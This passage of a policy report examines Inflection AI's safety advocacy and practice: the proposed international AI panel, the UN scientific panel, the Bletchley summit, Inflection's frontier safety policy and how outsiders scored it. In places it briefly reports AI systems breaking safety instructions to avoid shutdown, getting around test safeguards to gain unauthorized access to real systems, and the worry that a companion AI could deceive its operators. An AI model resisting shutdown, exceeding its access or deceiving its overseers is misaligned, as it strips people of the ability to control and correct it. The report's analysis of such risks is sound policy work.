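| Power to regulate | None | None | None |

The most important difference is that IPAIS was meant to receive reports from companies, and neither of the new bodies has that job. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own models, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that companies choose to share. Confidence in a model's safety therefore "largely depends on developer goodwill". Suleyman and Schmidt had hoped to change this in 2023, and governments needed this part of their plan most.

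The UN panel also covers far more than safety, including farming, schools, languages and children's rights. This breadth suits the UN's members, most of which depend on AI systems they cannot build or inspect, but it leaves the panel less time for frontier models. The panel also excludes military uses, which is a serious gap. Suleyman and Bremmer warned in August 2023 that the same systems that drive cars can drive tanks, and the panel has had to set aside even chemical and biological risks where they concern the military.

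The panel has worked faster than the Carnegie and Oxford researchers might have expected. It first met in March 2026 and wrote its preliminary report in three months, holding one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 meetings online. Its funding looks less secure, as its secretariat says the panel could not have done its work without contributions from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund.

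A strictly scientific mandate has not kept politics away from the UN's panel. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel* (2026) reported that the General Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. China and Russia voted in favor. Two Americans serve on the panel in a personal capacity. But the United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and its government is best placed to make frontier developers cooperate.

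### Did the panel spread alarm?

In October 2023 Lewis objected in the online magazine Spiked that such a panel would turn experts' fears into official doctrine. He wrongly described it as a body to regulate AI, a role its proposers had ruled out. His better argument was that experts, rather than politicians or the public, were making many of the most outlandish claims about AI. He thought an official panel would end the debate in their favor, as he believed the IPCC had done on climate.

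The UN panel's first report gives this prediction mixed support. Its members must record scientific disagreement as well as consensus, and they wrote that they could not yet draw confident conclusions about AI's effect on jobs or productivity, or about how far it raises the risk of a deliberate pandemic. Their openness about these gaps suggests that they weren't trying to close the debate. But they also warned of possible "catastrophic outcomes", and Ressa went further in the United Nations press release, saying that the risks to "our species" were too high. Most people will see the press release and not the report, so Lewis was partly right about what the public would hear.

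He was less accurate about the technology. He wrote that the AI of 2023 was "a million miles away" from a machine with agency, and doubted that AI could ever become one. The panel's report describes agents that plan and act toward goals with little or no human supervision, and laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

### How much did IPAIS influence what followed?

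On 26 October 2023, a week after the Financial Times article, the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, said he would propose a global expert panel at the summit to report on the state of AI science. He named the IPCC as his inspiration. His proposal resembled the article's, and the timing makes it plausible that the article helped, but von der Leyen had made a similar request weeks earlier, and Sunak could have taken the idea from her or directly from the IPCC.

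According to The Global Observatory's *Four Ways the International Scientific Panel on AI Should Approach AI Risk* (2025), the UN's scientific panel on AI began with an advisory body that the secretary-general created in 2023. That body recommended a scientific panel, governments accepted the recommendation in the Global Digital Compact of 2024, and Costa Rica and Spain then led difficult negotiations over the terms. Leila Minkara, on the website of the UN's information center in Washington, also calls the panel a direct product of the advisory body's recommendation.

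Bremmer signed the IPAIS outline and also served on the UN advisory body whose work led to the UN panel. He was one of about forty members, however, and his membership alone doesn't show that he brought the idea with him. Influence is easier to trace between the two bodies that governments created. Bengio leads the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, and the panel's first report repeatedly cites the 2026 International AI Safety Report, including for its main warning to policymakers.

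### The September 2026 call

Suleyman and Schmidt had wanted lawmakers to understand AI before they "charge head first into over-regulating". Policymakers need evidence to govern AI well, but by the time the evidence is clear, it may be too late to use it. If the panel's warning is right, governments can't wait until the science is settled to make rules.

On 21 September 2026, a group of leaders and ministers called for both rules and research on AI. Their statement, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), listed signatories from the European Commission and 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. The number of countries had risen to 21 by the next day. The signatories cited recent cases in which AI systems had got around test safeguards and gained unauthorized access to real systems. They called on companies to accept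 mandatory testing before release and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks. They asked governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and UN members to explore creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI passes certain capability thresholds.

The signatories did not say what law would make the testing mandatory. The proposed institution would still go well beyond IPAIS. Verification and crisis meetings are closer to the two regimes that Suleyman dropped in October 2023, although nobody in 2026 proposed international powers to take models down.

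The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India had not signed, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). American and Chinese companies develop almost all the leading general-purpose models, so an institution without those two countries could verify very little. The same week, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global agreement during his country's coming G20 presidency. In early October, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reported that the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had promised to keep seeking an international agreement despite American resistance. By late November, after the US midterm elections, officials in Brussels were again considering a global deal, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

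## What did Inflection do at Bletchley Park, and did its conduct match its advocacy?

On 1 and 2 November 2023 about 150 politicians, executives, academics and campaigners met at Bletchley Park in Britain for the first international summit on AI safety. Suleyman attended for Inflection. On the first day the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration. They agreed that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", deliberately or by accident, and named cybersecurity and biotechnology as particular worries. They promised to study these risks together and to meet again in South Korea and France.

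The Declaration set no binding rules. Chan and Lawless (2023), in *Nations pledge to work together to contain ‘catastrophic’ risks of artificial intelligence*, described it as light on details and noted that it proposed no way to regulate AI. In *On the UK Summit*, Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI policy, called the summit a success but regretted that the signatories had neglected existential risk.

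On the second day, a smaller group of governments and companies agreed that states would test the next generation of models before release, according to the UK government's *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance* (Kinnard, 2023) included Inflection among the companies that agreed to give deeper access to their models. But Sunak did not say whether testers would receive a model's weights or could only send it questions, as TIME's *U.K.’s AI Safety Summit Ends With Limited, but Meaningful, Progress* (2023) pointed out. In April 2024, Politico reported that three of four major developers had not yet given Britain the agreed access, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024).

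### What Suleyman said at the summit

Suleyman told journalists that governments should "focus on the big guys", who had the resources and were building the largest models. City AM's *Entrepreneur says ‘focus on the big guys’ at AI safety summit* quotes him calling these companies "we", so he was asking governments to start with firms like his own. He called open source "a real conundrum" because it helps academics and small start-ups but could also let anyone have an enormous effect on the world.

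Suleyman said that the formal sessions had exposed "significant disagreements" among delegates, between richer and poorer countries and between supporters and opponents of open source. China's vice minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, called for AI to be publicly available on open-source terms. Bengio warned that anyone could adapt a released model for malicious purposes.

Suleyman was also more open to a pause than he had been in New York three weeks earlier. At a press conference he still opposed stopping the next generation of models, but he said of a pause, "I don't rule it out." He thought the industry would have to consider one very seriously within the next five years or so. He saw no evidence that models of GPT-4's size could do catastrophic harm, but he expected models 1,000 times larger within three or four years.

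The official summary of a roundtable on losing control of AI, chaired by Singapore's communications minister, Josephine Teo, raised the possibility of an earlier pause. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit 2023* (2023) records the session's main points without attributing them to anyone. The participants agreed with Suleyman that current models posed no existential risk. But they thought suitable action "in the near term" might include tighter restrictions or "potentially even a pause" in some aspects of frontier development, provided governments could stop bad actors from evading it.

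By Suleyman's own timetable, the two positions were close. He said in September that Inflection would train models 100 times larger than existing frontier models within 18 months. If size was the reason to consider a pause, Inflection would have had to consider one by early 2025.

Participants also discussed several measures that resembled Suleyman's proposals, including a legal basis for the voluntary commitments, standards for how often a model may fail, and protection for elections, but left them all for later summits. Amba Kak, who ran the AI Now Institute, a research group, told TIME that there had been "a complete industry capture of this conversation". Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre who attended the first day, was more positive. In the Blavatnik School of Government's *Optimists, doomers and securo-pragmatists*, he called the event more a conference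 than a summit, but thought it had moved the world forward. He shared the worry that large companies might shape regulation to protect themselves.

### Inflection's frontier safety policy

Before the summit, the British government asked leading AI companies to describe their safety practices in nine areas. Six of them published their answers on 27 October, according to the UK government's *Leading frontier AI companies publish safety policies*. Inflection, the seventh, published a frontier safety policy on 30 October that described how it tested, secured and limited its most capable models.

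Inflection was most specific about testing before release. Inflection AI's *Our Policy on Frontier Safety* (2023) described an in-house safety team that did not answer to the product teams and could delay a launch or scrap a feature. The company could not release a model that failed the team's tests. Inflection also hired outside red-teamers, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. They included mental health professionals, a sensible choice for a chatbot that invited people to talk about their troubles. Other red-teamers had investigated whether the models posed a biological risk, and the company was extending this work to chemical, radiological and nuclear threats.

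Once a model was public, the safety team watched for misuse around the clock, with "tripwire" systems to alert staff when someone systematically tried to defeat its safeguards. Inflection had also started a closed trial that invited security researchers to report flaws, and planned to open it more widely by the end of the year. It said the trial was already helping staff find and fix problems. Suleyman was probably too confident when he told 80,000 Hours in September that no known trick could get round Pi's safeguards.

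The policy gave less detail on training data. The government wanted companies to find and remove data likely to give a model dangerous abilities. Inflection replied that its lawyers and chief executive reviewed all the data it used, but it did not describe removing any such data, although Suleyman had recommended this. The company said it limited access to its code and data, but kept most of its other security measures secret. It promised a technical safety paper, safety documents with every new model, and research in 2024 on the psychological effects of AI companions. On labelling AI-generated material, it said only that it was talking to other companies.

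The largest gap was in what the government called responsible capability scaling. A company was supposed to set out in advance which risks it would monitor, whom it would notify, and at what level of dangerous capability it would slow or pause its work. Inflection promised "a disciplined, phased approach", with safety checks at each increase in scale, but named no level of capability and no condition for stopping. It could withhold a finished model from the public based on its tests, but nothing in the policy would have made it halt a training run.

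Inflection's policy also omits much of what Suleyman wanted governments to require. It does not mention self-improvement or autonomy, the two abilities for which he sought special rules. It also leaves out the size of Inflection's latest model and the share of the research budget spent on safety, which Inflection could have published without waiting for a law. Some of the omissions are understandable because the government had asked only about its own nine areas, but it had asked directly about conditions for a pause.

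### How outsiders judged it

The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, a research centre at Cambridge, published a rapid review of the companies' answers. Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues compared the answers with 42 practices the government had recommended. Fifteen researchers gave a company two points for each practice it clearly met, one for each it might have met and none for each it failed to meet, and at least two people checked each score. Anthropic received 82% of the possible points, Google DeepMind and Microsoft 75%, OpenAI 74%, Amazon 58% and Meta 48%.

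The review covered only the six companies that had published on 27 October, so Inflection has no score. But the reviewers found that only Anthropic had published a responsible scaling policy, so Inflection's main omission was normal for the industry at the time.

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute judged the policies by what he thought survival required, and would have given all six companies an F because none came close to justifying the risks of building smarter-than-human AI. He left Inflection out because it was a late addition to the list. His collaborator Matthew Gray criticised Inflection in a comment below the article. Gray thought the company said the right things about red-teaming and security, but he was "pretty worried about their basic plan". He argued that an AI specialised in human psychology and in changing people's behaviour might become good at deceiving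 its operators, and that Inflection had shown no plan to study that danger.

Another commenter replied that a model trained on many books would learn about people anyway, and that every company at the summit had an interest in psychology. Gray offered no evidence that companion chatbots were more likely than others to escape control. But his complaint about the policy itself was fair. Inflection promised to study how companions affect people, but did not say how it would detect a model that was manipulating them or hiding its behaviour.

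In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies, including Inflection, on the eight voluntary commitments of July 2023. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and checked each one against evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Inflection scored 11 out of 30, or 36.7%, compared with an average of 53% for all 16 companies and 69% for the seven original signatories. It came last among those seven, 30 percentage points behind Amazon and Meta.

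Four of Inflection's 11 points were for the commitment to mark AI-generated sound and images, which many companies met automatically because they made no such models. Inflection and ten other companies got no points for protecting their model weights. But only Inflection and Google received credit for giving their safety teams real authority. In 2024, MIT Technology Review asked the seven original signatories how they had kept their commitments, and only Inflection did not respond.

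These results are weaker evidence about Suleyman than they look, because Wang and colleagues counted only what a company had disclosed, and most of the commitments did not require disclosure. Their cut-off also came nine months after Suleyman and his team had left Inflection. But he was responsible for what the company published in 2023, and given his complaint that the industry relied on "self-reporting", it could at least have reported more.

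### Did Inflection feed the race it warned about?

Suleyman's book urged people to find ways of "buying time" and "slowing down". In September 2023 Rob Wiblin asked Suleyman whether he was speeding up the race he wanted to slow, since Inflection was building one of the world's largest supercomputers and might train a model with 10 or 100 times the computation used for GPT-4.

Suleyman first answered that the main danger was proliferation, which would give small groups the powers of a state, and that a large model was not dangerous merely because it existed. This is a good reason to treat a closed model differently from one that anyone can download, but only if the closed model stays closed. Inflection's own safety policy warned that criminals could easily repurpose a leaked model, and the company published too little about its security for outsiders to judge the risk. Competitors also learn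 what is possible from larger models. Suleyman expected open-source developers to catch up within two or three years, so each advance at the frontier would bring forward the proliferation he feared. A commenter on the interview added that whenever a company sells access to a model, it spreads some of the model's power.

His second reply was that abstaining would change nothing, because governments, researchers and companies all had overwhelming reasons to build these models. Later events give this some support, since other companies went on building larger models after he left Inflection in March 2024. But he and his team had moved to Microsoft, so they never left the industry, and nobody can say how much Inflection's spending had sped up its rivals in 2023. Every developer can also make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none will stop. The same commenter pointed out that only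 a handful of companies were in the race, and thought a chief executive who feared extinction would at least try to get them to slow down together. Suleyman's calls for binding rules partly answer this, since a law would bind his rivals too. But he had not proposed a joint slowdown, and he opposed the pause that others proposed.

Finally, he argued that participants shape the rules, and he thought that signing the voluntary commitments let him keep safety at the centre of the discussion. He clearly gained access to the discussions at the White House and then at Bletchley Park. It's harder to show that he made the rules stricter, since the governments at Bletchley postponed the ideas closest to his own. The two replies are also hard to reconcile. If Inflection was too small to affect the pace of AI, it needed some other reason to think it could affect the rules. Its access to the White House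 may have been such a reason, but it gained that access by building large models.

### The risk of misaligned systems

All three replies assumed that training a larger model was safe in itself, but a misaligned model might pursue aims its makers did not intend. Suleyman told Wiblin that this would become a legitimate concern in eight, ten or twelve years, and that people should plan for it now. He did not believe a model would suddenly deceive its makers and seize resources, and he thought the "obsession with superintelligence" had put off policymakers who might have listened to warnings about misuse.

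Inflection had sounded less relaxed in July, when it wrote in *The precautionary principle* (2023) that at some point in the next decade an AI might "quickly" become better than people at every cognitive task. That is compatible with a forecast of about ten years, but a company that expects a rapid change needs to know how to recognise its start. Critics such as the commenter on Wiblin's interview thought that nobody knew when self-improvement would begin and that gambling on a date was absurd. They were right that the policy needed a safeguard against error. Inflection had no test for self-improvement or autonomy, so it had no agreed point at which it would have had to admit that Suleyman's estimate was wrong.

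Suleyman, by then at Microsoft, gave a similar estimate in a December 2025 interview with Bloomberg (2025). He said he saw no sign that AI systems were improving themselves or operating autonomously, and expected these abilities to emerge in the next five or perhaps ten years. The autonomous agents and shutdown tests in the UN panel's report seven months later suggest that the eight to twelve years he gave in 2023 is too long for a company to wait before testing its own models for such behaviour, although they do not show that a model can escape human control in the real world.

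### What Inflection did after Suleyman left

Inflection made another safety promise on 21 May 2024, two months after Suleyman left, when it and 15 other companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Silicon UK's *AI Safety Summit 2024* (2024) lists it by name. The companies promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks. According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks*, they also agreed that before the next summit they would publish frameworks explaining how they would measure those risks. That summit took place in Paris in February 2025.

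Inflection missed the deadline. METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, tracks these frameworks. By December 2025, 20 companies had made the promise, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counted twelve published policies, none of them Inflection's. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Inflection among six signatories that had yet to publish, including the French developer Mistral. Microsoft, where Suleyman now works, had published a policy.

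Inflection's policy of October 2023 is not the framework it promised in Seoul, because it predates that promise and sets no risk thresholds. Inflection had already lost its chief executive and his team when it signed. That weakens the argument, which might otherwise be reasonable, that a company that has stopped competing at the frontier has little to put in such a framework.

Publishing a framework would not have proved much by itself. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assesses what the twelve published frameworks commit companies to do, using 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. By July 2026 companies had updated their frameworks, but the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still found them weak on enforcement. Even so, a framework gives outsiders promises to check, and Inflection has given them none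 under the Seoul commitments.

Inflection AI published its *Crisis Prevention and Safety Protocol* (2025, last updated 22 December) to meet a requirement of a Californian law on companion chatbots. The protocol explains how Pi responds when a user mentions suicide or self-harm.
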